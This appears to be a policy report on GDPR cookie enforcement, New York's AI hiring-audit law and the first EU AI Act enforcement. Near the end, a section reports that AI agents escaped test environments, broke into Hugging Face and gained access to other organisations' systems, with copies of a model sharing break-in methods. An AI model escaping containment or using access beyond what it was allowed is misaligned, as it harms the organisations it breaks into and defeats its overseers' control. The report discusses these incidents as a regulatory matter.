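CNIL published its final recommendation on cookies on 1 October 2020 and gave websites until 31 March 2021 to follow it. Refusing cookies had to be as easy as accepting them. Dimova and colleagues found no jump in reject options on archived French pages after the recommendation or after the grace period ended. They date the recommendation to January 2020, when CNIL released a draft.

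On 31 December 2021, CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million. According to Reed Smith's *Cookie fines in France in January 2022*, visitors could accept Google's cookies with one click but needed five to refuse them. On Facebook, refusing took three actions. DW's *France fines Google, Facebook over cookies* (2022) reports that the companies had three months to change their banners, after which each would owe €100,000 for every day of delay.

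According to Reed Smith, CNIL seems to have based the fines on an estimate of the advertising revenue each company had earned from people who might have refused if refusing had been easier. A fine calculated this way is meant to make leaving out the refusal button unprofitable, so that a company cannot treat the penalty as a business cost.

By March 2022, 16.08% more French websites had a reject option, and by September a further 21.69% had one. Dimova and colleagues suggest that some owners reacted to the fines immediately, while others waited until Google announced a new banner on 21 April. Google used the new design across the EU, and Meta made similar changes outside France, so the two French decisions changed the banners people saw in countries whose own regulators had not acted.

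These percentages are imprecise because the French sample is small. It contained only 81 sites that had a detectable banner throughout the six years, and 34 of them offered a reject option in September 2024, so the jump depends on a few dozen sites at most. Reject options also spread elsewhere in 2022, though more slowly, increasing by 7.5% across all 30 countries.

French websites were under pressure from formal orders as well as fines. CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023) describes 125 online checks that led to 94 formal orders during 2021. CNIL's *Cookies equally easily accepted or refused* (2021) reports that about 20 organisations received orders in May and corrected their practices. About 40 more received orders in July. CNIL's *Refusing cookies should be as easy as accepting them* (2021) announced about 30 more on 14 December, about two weeks before the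 fines. Some of the change in early 2022 could have come from companies that had just received an order or heard about one.

CNIL also counted the third-party cookies that websites set before visitors made a choice. These cookies belong to a company other than the site itself, and counting them is a better indicator of tracking than checking whether a site has a button. The count covered the 1,000 most popular sites in France from January 2021 to August 2022.

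| Third-party cookies before any click | January 2021 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% of sites | 29% of sites |
| More than six | 24% of sites | 12% of sites |

The share of sites with the heaviest tracking halved in 19 months, so the campaign probably changed more than the look of banners. But CNIL evaluated its own campaign without a comparison group. Some third-party cookies are necessary for a site to function, and CNIL warns that cookie counts alone do not show whether a site broke the law.

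CNIL could act quickly against Google and Facebook because the one-stop-shop does not cover ePrivacy rules. From 2020 to 2022, it imposed eight cookie sanctions totalling €421 million. It could hardly have combined guidance, orders and fines so closely if it had had to send each case abroad.

### Warnings with a deadline

noyb tried to get similar results without any official power. As noyb (2021) explains, the group built software that recognised unlawful banners and generated a complaint for each one, which its lawyers then reviewed. On 31 May 2021 it sent draft complaints to more than 500 companies. Each company also received a guide to changing its settings and had a month to comply before noyb filed the complaint with an authority.

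noyb (2021) reports that companies fixed 42% of the violations within 30 days. Dimova and colleagues repeat this figure as the share of websites that fixed their problems, which makes the campaign look more successful than it was. Only 18% of the 516 websites in noyb's count fixed everything, and the group filed complaints against the other 422. The results for each kind of violation varied widely.

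| Violation | Companies that fixed it |
|---|---|
| Boxes ticked in advance | 68% |
| Misleading button colours | 46% |
| No reject option | 42% |
| Tracking without consent, based on "legitimate interest" | 22% |
| No easy way to withdraw consent | 18% |

Companies were most willing to remove pre-ticked boxes, which the Court of Justice had already ruled out. They were much less willing to stop claiming they could track people without consent, which would have lost them more data. Being easy to detect was not enough to get a violation fixed, since few companies added a missing withdrawal link even though its absence is as easy to see as that of a reject button.

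The campaign had no comparison group, but sites changed so quickly that the general trend is unlikely to explain much of the change. Of the sites that noyb warned about a missing reject option, 42% added one within a month, whereas reject options spread by only about 0.4 percentage points a month in the archived pages that Dimova's team studied.

The largest companies were the least responsive. noyb separately reviewed custom banners on 36 major sites, including those of Amazon, Twitter, Google and Facebook, and all the companies refused to settle. Other companies said they wanted a clear ruling first, or feared losing out to competitors that ignored the rules. Some rejected guidance from another country's authority, even though the same EU law applied to them.

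A later round of warnings had less effect. noyb's *Final round of “One Trust” cookie banners* reports that companies using OneTrust's banners fixed only 24% of the violations, even though they had 60 days, twice as long as before. noyb calls the remaining sites "hopeless cases", since more cooperative ones had already changed. But noyb was also still waiting for the first decisions on the complaints it had filed in August 2021, and companies may have noticed that nothing had happened to those that ignored the first warning.

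Regulators that sent their own warnings got a better response.

| Campaign | Who received a warning | What they risked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| noyb, 2021 | 516 websites | A complaint to an authority after 30 days | 18% fixed everything |
| noyb, OneTrust round | Websites using OneTrust | A complaint to an authority after 60 days | 20% fixed everything |
| CNIL, July 2021 | About 40 organisations | A fine of up to 2% of turnover after seven weeks | 30 complied, four asked for more time and four did not reply |
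| ICO, 2025 | 585 websites | An investigation and an enforcement notice | 564 passed a later check |

The totals are not directly comparable, because noyb tested for many violations and CNIL's July orders concerned only how easy it was to refuse cookies. On that issue alone, about 80% of the organisations that received CNIL's orders complied, according to CNIL's *Refusing cookies should be as easy as accepting them*, while 42% of the companies that noyb warned about a missing reject option added one. CNIL's targets ran high-traffic websites, so they may have had more staff to make the change and more to lose from publicity. Still, the threat of a fine from the regulator itself probably explains part of the difference.

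The largest official campaign was British. In January 2025 the UK regulator, the ICO, announced that it would check the country's 1,000 most visited websites. It had already tested the top 200 and written to 134 of them about their use of cookies (ICO 2025). By December, it had found 585 sites that failed at first. It sent letters, opened investigations where the letters did not work, and issued preliminary enforcement notices in 17 cases. Only 21 of the 585 sites still failed, so about 96% had made the necessary changes.

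Most sites evidently changed before the ICO reached the last of these steps. The 17 notices amount to about 3% of the sites that had failed, and the ICO mentions no fines. Some owners may have acted before they received a letter. Of the first 200 sites tested, 67% had problems, compared with about 56% of the 800 tested later. The January announcement could explain part of that difference, but the later sites were also less popular and may have carried fewer advertising cookies.

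Two of the three British checks concerned the cookies a site set rather than the design of its banner, so a site could not pass by adding a reject button that did nothing. Passing these checks is therefore better evidence of substantive compliance than a count of buttons. However, the results come from a regulator reporting on its own target, and they cover only the most visited sites, which are the easiest for a regulator to watch.

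### Do fines work?

The national campaigns suggest that pressure from regulators works, but the largest statistical study, by Nouwens and colleagues, found no detectable effect from a country's history of fines. The choice of platform explained 17.8% of the variation in compliance, while national guidance explained 0.8%.

Dimova and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion by comparing whole countries. They found 287 cookie cases in a public database of GDPR decisions. The number of cases in a country correlated at 0.42 with the share of its cookie banners that offered a reject option, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The existence of guidance correlated at 0.62. In September 2024, an average of 38% of banners offered a reject option in countries with guidance, compared with 24% in the others.

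When noyb surveyed data protection officers, they named fines as the strongest influence on their companies and ranked European guidelines near the bottom.

Some of this disagreement comes from how each study measured fines. Nouwens and colleagues recorded only whether a country had imposed any, so Hungary, with €25,000 in cookie fines, counts the same as France, with €645 million. Their measure also doesn't account for when a fine was imposed or whether anyone heard about it. They acknowledge these problems and warn against taking the result as proof that fines are ineffective.

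Dimova's team counted cases, and many of those ended without a fine. Denmark had 15 cases, no recorded cookie fines and the highest share of banners with a reject option. Germany and Austria also ranked well without recorded fines. Companies in these countries may have responded to orders or criticism, or may have been more inclined to comply already. The correlation of 0.42 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of fines.

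Guidance is hard to measure too, because authorities recommend different things and researchers disagree about which countries have guidance. Under Italy's guidelines, the visitor's first action should serve to give consent and never to refuse it, which Dimova and colleagues read as discouraging a reject button of equal standing. They still count Italy as a country with guidance. Nouwens and colleagues count Sweden and Portugal as having guidance, while Dimova's team lists no guidelines for either.

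Neither study can establish cause. An authority that cares about cookies is likely to both publish guidance and open more cases, so their effects are difficult to separate. Causation may also run the other way. Austria had one of the highest average rates over the six years, but its authority did not publish guidance until 2023. Slovakia had neither guidance nor recorded cases and still reached 43% in 2024, perhaps because companies changed their banners across several countries at once. One member of Dimova's team works for CNIL, and the paper presents CNIL's campaign as a success, but the method and country figures are open to inspection.

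### Why 0.8% and 0.62 can both be right

The two findings about guidance can both be true because the 0.8% describes differences among individual websites and the 0.62 describes differences among countries.

Websites in the same country have the same national regulator, so its guidance cannot explain why one Spanish shop has a lawful banner and its competitor does not. The choice of platform can explain such differences because it varies from site to site. Knowing how much of the variation in compliance lies between countries helps in judging the role of guidance.

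A rough calculation is possible from the published figures. Score each banner 1 if it passes the test and 0 if it fails. With a pass rate of 15%, the total variance is:

0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275

The pass rates of the countries have a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points, or 0.059. Squaring this gives the variance between countries, about 0.0035. The share of the total is then:

0.0035 ÷ 0.1275 = 2.7%

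Differences between countries account for only 2.7% of the variation among websites, so no country-level factor could explain more than that. Guidance explained 0.8%, about 30% of that maximum. This corresponds to a country-level correlation of about 0.54 (the square root of 0.30), close to the 0.62 that Dimova and colleagues found.

The estimate is rough because it combines data from different samples. The regression covers about 270,000 target sites, whereas the pass rates cover 169,901 banners. Repeating the calculation with all target sites gives a correlation of about 0.57 instead of 0.62, so the mismatch does not change the conclusion. The correlation of 0.62 is also uncertain because it is based on 23 countries, and its 95% confidence interval is about 0.28 to 0.82.

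The two studies therefore roughly agree about guidance. They do not show that guidance works better than cases, since the interval for the 0.42 correlation is even wider, from just above zero to about 0.71. The 17.8% for platforms also does not mean that regulators can achieve more than 20 times as much by focusing on suppliers. If identical guidance from every authority in Europe had doubled the pass rate, it would have explained none of the variation, because every country would have had it.

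In the regression, the pass rate was 2.8 percentage points higher in countries with guidance, after allowing for platform, popularity and fines. That is a modest difference, but the model predicts a pass rate of only 2.6% for the most popular sites with no platform, guidance or fines. The estimate may also understate the effect of guidance, because if guidance leads an owner to switch to a better platform, the model counts the improvement as an effect of the platform.

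This also helps explain the officers' answers. Companies learn from guidance what to change, and a fine gives their managers a reason to do it now. In France, reject buttons began to spread faster more than a year after the recommendation became available. Without it, though, other website operators would have found it harder to tell what the fines on Google and Facebook required of them.

### Acting against a shared supplier

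A regulator that gets a supplier to change its product can reach thousands of websites without contacting each owner. OneTrust's case suggests that outside pressure can lead a supplier to make such a change. noyb reports that OneTrust alerted its customers after the first complaints and changed its standard settings. Dimova and colleagues report that the share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33.33% in March 2021 to 47.47% in December 2022.

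Dimova's team attributes this mainly to website owners, because noyb had written to them. That explanation omits the new default settings, which could have helped customers that noyb never contacted. noyb says many of them changed their banners but gives no figures. Even so, fewer than half of OneTrust's customers offered a reject option by the end of 2022. A supplier that changes its defaults may still let customers keep an older design.

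The Belgian data protection authority acted against IAB Europe, the trade body behind the common format for consent records. In February 2022 it ruled that IAB Europe shared legal responsibility for those records as a controller, fined it €250,000 and gave it two months to present a plan for correcting the system.

IAB Europe appealed, arguing that it only wrote the standard and did not decide how anyone used personal data. The Brussels court hearing the appeal referred the question to the Court of Justice, which ruled in March 2024. The Court held that a consent record can be personal data and that IAB Europe could be jointly responsible for creating and using it. That responsibility did not automatically extend to what advertisers did with people's data afterwards.

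In May 2025 the Brussels court annulled the Belgian authority's decision for procedural flaws. It then ruled on the merits itself, confirming that IAB Europe was jointly responsible for the consent records and upholding the fine. It rejected the authority's claim that IAB Europe was also responsible for the advertising auctions that follow.

In May 2023, while the case was still going on, IAB Europe announced a new version of the framework that removed "legitimate interest" as a basis for personalised advertising and content on every participating platform. It also required clearer descriptions and made banners state how many companies wanted the data. In noyb's campaign, by contrast, only 22% of the companies relying on legitimate interest had given it up after a warning.

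That is a strong argument for acting against suppliers, but the evidence covers only the framework's rules. An advertiser can continue to use data as before even when the consent record shows the correct legal basis. The framework is also less widely used than its importance to advertisers suggests. Nouwens and colleagues used its technical signal to identify 11.7% of the platform banners they found in 2024. IAB Europe also had a strong reason to litigate for three years because it was defending its central product, whereas a website owner who receives a letter about a missing button can usually fix it in an afternoon.

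### Ordering a service to stop

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to immediately stop using the personal data of people in Italy. The authority said OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for using it to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy in response.

In April the authority listed what OpenAI had to do before the service could return, and gave it until the end of the month for most of the changes. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, less than a month after the block. It had:

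- published more information about how it used personal data for training, including data about people who did not use ChatGPT
- given people in Europe a form to object to that use
- offered a way to request the deletion of inaccurate information
- asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or were at least 13 and had a parent's permission

Few GDPR cases have changed a large company's product so quickly. Unlike a fine, the order immediately cut OpenAI off from its Italian users. OpenAI could appeal, but waiting for the outcome would have kept the service offline. A company appealing an Irish fine can keep the money and continue the disputed practice until the appeal is decided.

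A company can make most of these changes in a few weeks. OpenAI did not have to withdraw or retrain the model. It said that correcting inaccurate statements was not technically possible, so it offered deletion instead. The age check relied on users telling the truth. The order improved notices and gave people new choices, but it postponed the question of whether the training had been lawful.

The authority returned to that question in December 2024 with a €15 million fine. It concluded that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had failed to be transparent or to check users' ages properly. The fine took 21 months, and the changes from the first four weeks had reached users long before it was issued. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in 2026.

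Another Italian case suggests that regulators need to follow up after such an order. In February 2023 the same authority ordered the company behind Replika, an AI companion, to stop using Italian users' data, partly because of the risk to children. It later fined the company €5 million. Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* (2026) reports that the developer lacked adequate age checks even though it claimed to exclude minors.

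For an order to work, the regulator also needs some leverage over the company. Clearview AI, an American company, collected photographs of faces from the internet to build a search tool for investigators. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million, and authorities in France and Greece ordered it to delete the images, according to Financier Worldwide. Clearview had no office in the EU and few customers there to lose. In 2023 the French authority, CNIL, added a €5.2 million penalty because Clearview had not shown that it had complied with CNIL's order.

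### What the successful cases had in common

CNIL's orders, the British review and, to a lesser extent, noyb's warnings dealt with a concrete rule. The requirement that refusing be as easy as accepting leaves some room for argument about colours and placement, but anyone can count the clicks each choice takes. The Italian authority began with broader complaints about ChatGPT and made progress after it turned them into a list of changes. Companies resisted more when the dispute concerned the legal basis of their business, as with legitimate interest.

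The violations were also visible from outside. noyb's software could scan a website without its owner's cooperation, and CNIL and the ICO could open the same page as any visitor. This made it easy to check hundreds of sites and see whether they had changed. Italy's data protection authority could see whether ChatGPT had a privacy notice and an age screen, but it took much longer to examine whether its training was lawful.

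Deadlines seem to have worked best when they were addressed to specific organisations. France's six-month grace period applied to every website, and reject options did not become much more common when it ended. The July 2021 orders gave about 40 named organisations until 6 September to comply, and most did. The ICO's announcements give no deadlines for individual sites, but the regulator wrote directly to each site that failed and had publicly promised to finish its work by the end of 2025.

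Recipients also had reason to expect a sanction. CNIL had fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million in December 2020, a few months before sending its first orders. The ICO opened investigations when letters did not work. noyb could only pass its complaints to authorities, and the response weakened before those authorities had decided any of them. In the ChatGPT case, OpenAI started making changes after the sanction had begun.

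These conditions usually appeared together, so we cannot tell from the cases which of them matters most or whether all are necessary. They are also easier to meet for a consent banner than for most of what companies do with data, so the successes are weaker evidence of how enforcement would affect conduct that only the company can observe.

The effects of a successful campaign may not last without further checks. The ICO plans to keep testing the top 1,000 sites because it expects some might return to their old practices if they thought nobody was looking. According to CNIL's *Cookie regulation* (2025), the French authority fined Google €325 million in September 2025, partly over cookies. It was CNIL's third fine against the company in five years for breaking the cookie rules.

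## What has happened where AI rules already apply?

The first AI rules have had mixed results. New York City has required yearly bias audits of hiring software since 2023, but few employers have published one, and the city's regulator missed most of the problems that state auditors later found. Hardly anyone has measured compliance with the parts of the EU's AI Act that have applied since 2025. But the AI Office sent its first formal requests to AI companies 22 days after it gained the power to send them. By December 2026, the European Commission was reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

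### New York City's audit rule

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants, or employees seeking promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

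The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which the auditor calculates for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a CV-screening tool passes 400 of 1,000 men and 240 of 800 women on to a recruiter. The selection rate is 40% for men and 30% for women, a ratio of 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and a rejected applicant's lawyer can read the published figure. An employer with a poor result therefore has a reason not to publish it.

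According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also let the auditor or a standards body decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can leave out data from certain periods if the public summary mentions this.

Employers have even more freedom over whether the law applies to them. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a human decision. The city's 2023 rules interpret this narrowly, as tools whose output is the only factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion reached in another way. An employer whose recruiters see an AI score next to each CV can therefore decide that the score counts for no more than the applicant's experience, and skip the audit. It doesn't have to register or explain that decision. NYSSCPA reports that Jacob Metcalf,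 who co-wrote the best-known study of the law, said employers have "almost unlimited discretion" over whether they are covered.

*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) lists fines of $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to $546,500. For most employers, the chance of getting caught probably matters more than the size of the fine.

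### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents as a job applicant would. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). Columbia News Service reported that a public tracker listed only 25 companies with published audits in September 2024, more than a year after enforcement began.

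It would be wrong to conclude that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit might be in any of these positions:

- It doesn't use a hiring algorithm.
- It uses one but gives the output too little weight for the law to apply.
- It has published an audit somewhere the students did not find.
- It uses a tool that the law covers and has ignored the duty.

Only the last is a clear violation, and nobody outside the company can tell it apart from the others. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Missing notices are just as hard to interpret, because an employer can email the notice to candidates instead of posting it with the job.

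Researchers who studied cookie banners did not have this problem, because they could record a site's cookies and see whether it needed a banner.

The published audits probably give too favourable a picture of hiring software. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but Wright and colleagues point out that employers' discretion could also explain the result. A company that gets a ratio of 0.6 can have its recruiters give the score less weight, decide that the law no longer applies and publish nothing.

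Even where the audits and notices existed, they did little for applicants. The researchers described looking for them as "challenging, time-consuming and frustrating", according to NYSSCPA. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account of the study by one of the organisations behind it, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use them. Privacy policies have had much the same weakness under the GDPR.

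### What the state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforced Local Law 144. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

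The 17 instances are potential violations, one company could account for several, and the 32 companies may not be typical, so these figures do not establish a violation rate of 53%. They do suggest that the department was checking badly, since both groups of reviewers looked at the same companies.

The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to the Comptroller's summary, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble spotting violations when an employer had not disclosed its use of AI or posted an audit. The department could not rely on complaints to find these violations, because applicants often don't know that software has screened them.

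Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. As with consent banners, a few suppliers dominate the market. According to AI Audits USA, an academic study from 2025 found that DCI, Holistic AI and BABL AI had produced more than half of the published audits.

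New York's experience resembles the weaker parts of the GDPR record. The law lets a company decide whether it has a duty, much as the GDPR does with impact assessments, and the regulator rarely questioned the company's decision. The AI Act similarly lets providers decide whether a listed system is exempt because it poses no significant risk, but they must register the systems they exempt. An authority could therefore pursue a provider for leaving an exempt hiring tool off the register, whereas New York's regulator has no comparable violation to pursue.

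### The AI Act's first duties

The AI Act's prohibitions and its AI literacy duty have applied since February 2025. No published study appears to have measured compliance with either. Enforcement of the prohibitions began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), so companies had little reason to fear a penalty during the first 18 months.

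Outsiders would struggle to measure compliance with the prohibitions. A call centre that analyses its employees' voices for signs of frustration is breaking the ban on emotion recognition at work, but the software runs on the company's own systems, so researchers would need access to those systems or employees willing to talk. Training courses held under the literacy duty are easy to count, but the count wouldn't show whether anyone uses AI more safely.

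The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and compliance with them should be easier to check because the Commission has issued a template for the training-content summary that every provider must publish. A researcher could list the providers, look for each one's summary and compare it with the template in a few weeks.

The available evidence instead comes from journalists. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported in January 2026 that several major companies appeared slow to comply and that their disclosures were vague. By August many developers had still given only brief information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Neither report gives a compliance rate, but both describe companies publishing less than the law seems to require, as many did in their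 GDPR privacy policies.

As in New York, a missing summary isn't always a violation. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A count of violations would therefore have to record when each model came out, and a provider might argue that its latest release is only an update of an older model.

Most of the AI Act's transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes, took effect only in August 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*, so it is too early to know how well companies comply. The European Commission reports that more than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, but signing does not show that they follow it.

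### Who signed the Code of Practice

In July 2025, the Commission published a separate General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and providers can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects other providers to comply with the three chapters in another way.

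When the duties began in August 2025, the Commission's list of companies that had signed the code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, which develops Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

Regulators took three years to approve the first EU-wide codes of conduct under the GDPR, but most of the leading Western developers signed the AI code within weeks. The code needed support from only a few companies, and it gave them a clearer way to meet duties that the AI Act describes in general terms.

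Companies that sign the safety chapter commit to writing a framework for identifying and reducing systemic risks, and to reporting to the AI Office on how they apply it to each model. These commitments matter only if they change how companies test and release models. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and agents from both companies later broke out of test environments. That doesn't prove that either company broke the code, since even careful testing can go wrong. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also mentions a hacking incident involving a Meta model. There are too few companies and incidents to tell whether signing made a difference.

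### The first formal requests

Before August 2026, the AI Office had to rely on companies' cooperation. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to provide access to Claude Mythos, which had raised concerns about cyberattacks. According to IAPP, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would obtain access, if needed, once its powers began.

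The Next Web reports that Anthropic agreed to share the model in June, after the EU had asked for months. The AI Office could not have compelled it to do so until about two months later. The approaching deadline may have influenced Anthropic, as the prospect of a sanction seems to have influenced French websites, but Anthropic could have had other reasons.

According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office had said it preferred to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and would use its formal powers if these did not resolve its concerns. On 24 August, the office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose company represents providers in the EU, had found the office "very cooperative" until then. He reads the requests as a sign that the office now expects providers to have their documents ready.

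More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, Borak reports. These asked how the companies complied with copyright rules, and went to developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety. Euractiv lists the topics:

- how they protect a model from theft, whether by people or by an AI system
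- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with those evaluators' safety recommendations
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

Contacting so many companies at once is more like the British regulator's review of the 1,000 most visited websites than the GDPR's complaint-by-complaint cases. It also lets the AI Office compare answers from competing companies, which data protection authorities could seldom do. If most developers let outsiders test a model for several weeks and one allows two days, the office can ask that company why.

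The answers are still the companies' own descriptions of what they do. To check them, the office can use stronger powers. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can start by requesting documents, then evaluate a model itself and require the provider to take specific measures. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission opens and closes proceedings that can end in a fine.

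If a company does not reply to one of these requests, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for failing to answer, according to Euractiv. The Commission can therefore penalise a refusal without first proving that the model was unsafe.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* reports that technical details presented in August showed many copies of a model sharing ways to break in, rather than a single rogue agent. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained access to three other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

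Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, an official said in a report published by Euronext. They also handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission records that on 9 October it called a special meeting of its scientific advisers about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

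Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests on 14 October. Lawyers immediately questioned whether the AI Act applied, because both incidents happened during tests and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He also called it a stretch to treat an escape as putting an agent into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report. Küsters similarly thinks the exemption probably puts the Hugging Face incident outside the Act's reporting rules.

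A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. The incident affected some of Hugging Face's customers in the EU.

Whether the AI Act covers agents is less controversial. The Act does not define "agent", but the European Commission says an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The dispute is about when those rules start to apply.

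The text of the Act offers some support to each side. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the accident involved Hugging Face's real servers. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which an accident hardly fits. Article 55 may help the Commission more. It requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. Including development would make little sense if everything before a model's release were exempt.

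The Commission may therefore have a better case if it focuses on how the companies assessed risks rather than on the escapes. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Both readings cause problems. If the exemption covers escapes, the AI Office has little power over a new model when its developer knows least about what it can do. If the Commission is right, whether the Act applies to an escaped agent depends partly on which company it happens to break into, and an agent that broke into a company with no European customers might remain outside the Act.

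On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. That was still the position on 6 December, when Stanciuc published an account of the report. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's questions, so it isn't clear whether they will rely on the exemption.

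Under the GDPR, companies resisted most when a case affected their main business. A fight over the exemption would follow the same pattern, because how freely an AI developer may test its unreleased models affects its main business.

### Was the AI Office really faster?

The AI Office sent formal requests within 22 days and, if Bloomberg is right, was ready to open investigations about four months after its powers began. The Irish authority took four years and seven months to decide the first complaints about Facebook and Instagram. These figures cover different stages of enforcement, so they don't show that the AI Office is faster. Ireland also opened inquiries into large technology companies during the GDPR's first year, and the delays came afterwards. The AI Office has not yet issued a decision against any provider.

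Some GDPR cases also moved quickly. France fined Google €50 million in January 2019, less than eight months after the law took effect, and Italy's order against ChatGPT led to changes within weeks. In both cases one authority could act without waiting for another country. The AI Office can always do the same when it supervises general-purpose models, so its quick start is more consistent with the GDPR record than a comparison with Ireland suggests.

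The office also had a head start, because its officials spent the year before its powers took effect talking to the companies. Data protection authorities, by contrast, had to start enforcing the GDPR against companies in every industry on the day it took effect in May 2018. The office was still adding staff, with 38 more people joining, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic reported the incidents themselves. The Commission's scientific advisers worried that many others may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. New York's regulator had trouble finding violations that employers kept quiet about, and the AI Office could have the same trouble with tests run entirely inside a company. Its confidential whistleblower channel may help, but only if employees notice a problem and are willing to report it.

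Political pressure could slow further enforcement of the AI Act. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026, The Next Web reports. The Commission still sent its first AI Act requests the following month, but fining OpenAI or Anthropic would be a bigger test of whether it will enforce the Act under that pressure.

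## Which AI Act duties resemble those that worked under the GDPR?

Three AI Act duties most resemble the GDPR rules that worked: the new ban on tools that undress people in photos, the requirement to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and the requirement to publish a summary of a model's training data. Outsiders can check whether companies comply, and compliance by a few dozen companies matters most. Risk management for high-risk systems and the rights assessment by deployers are closer to the GDPR's impact assessments, so they will probably produce more documents than changes in practice. The safety duties for the most capable models have no close equivalent in the GDPR, and the forecast for them is the least certain.

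### How far the comparison holds

Zhou describes the AI Act as a product safety law, which should help enforcement in one way. Taking a product off the market is an ordinary remedy in product safety, and Italy's order against ChatGPT suggests that companies respond faster to losing access to users than to a fine they can appeal.

But inspectors work best when they have an agreed test. A laboratory can measure the lead in a toy's paint and compare it with a legal limit. No such limit exists for unfairness in software that ranks job applicants, and the standards that might set one are late. The advantage therefore applies more to blatant violations than to weak risk management.

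The rules on general-purpose models also apply to far fewer companies than the GDPR does. Millions of organisations handle personal data, from Google to village dentists, but the AI Office needed to contact only a little over 30 developers in its first round of requests. One regulator can get to know that many companies, which makes these rules more likely to work. The advantage is smaller once a case reaches court, because the GDPR's slowest cases were also against a few rich companies. The rules on high-risk systems don't share this advantage, because employers, banks and public bodies across Europe will use those systems.

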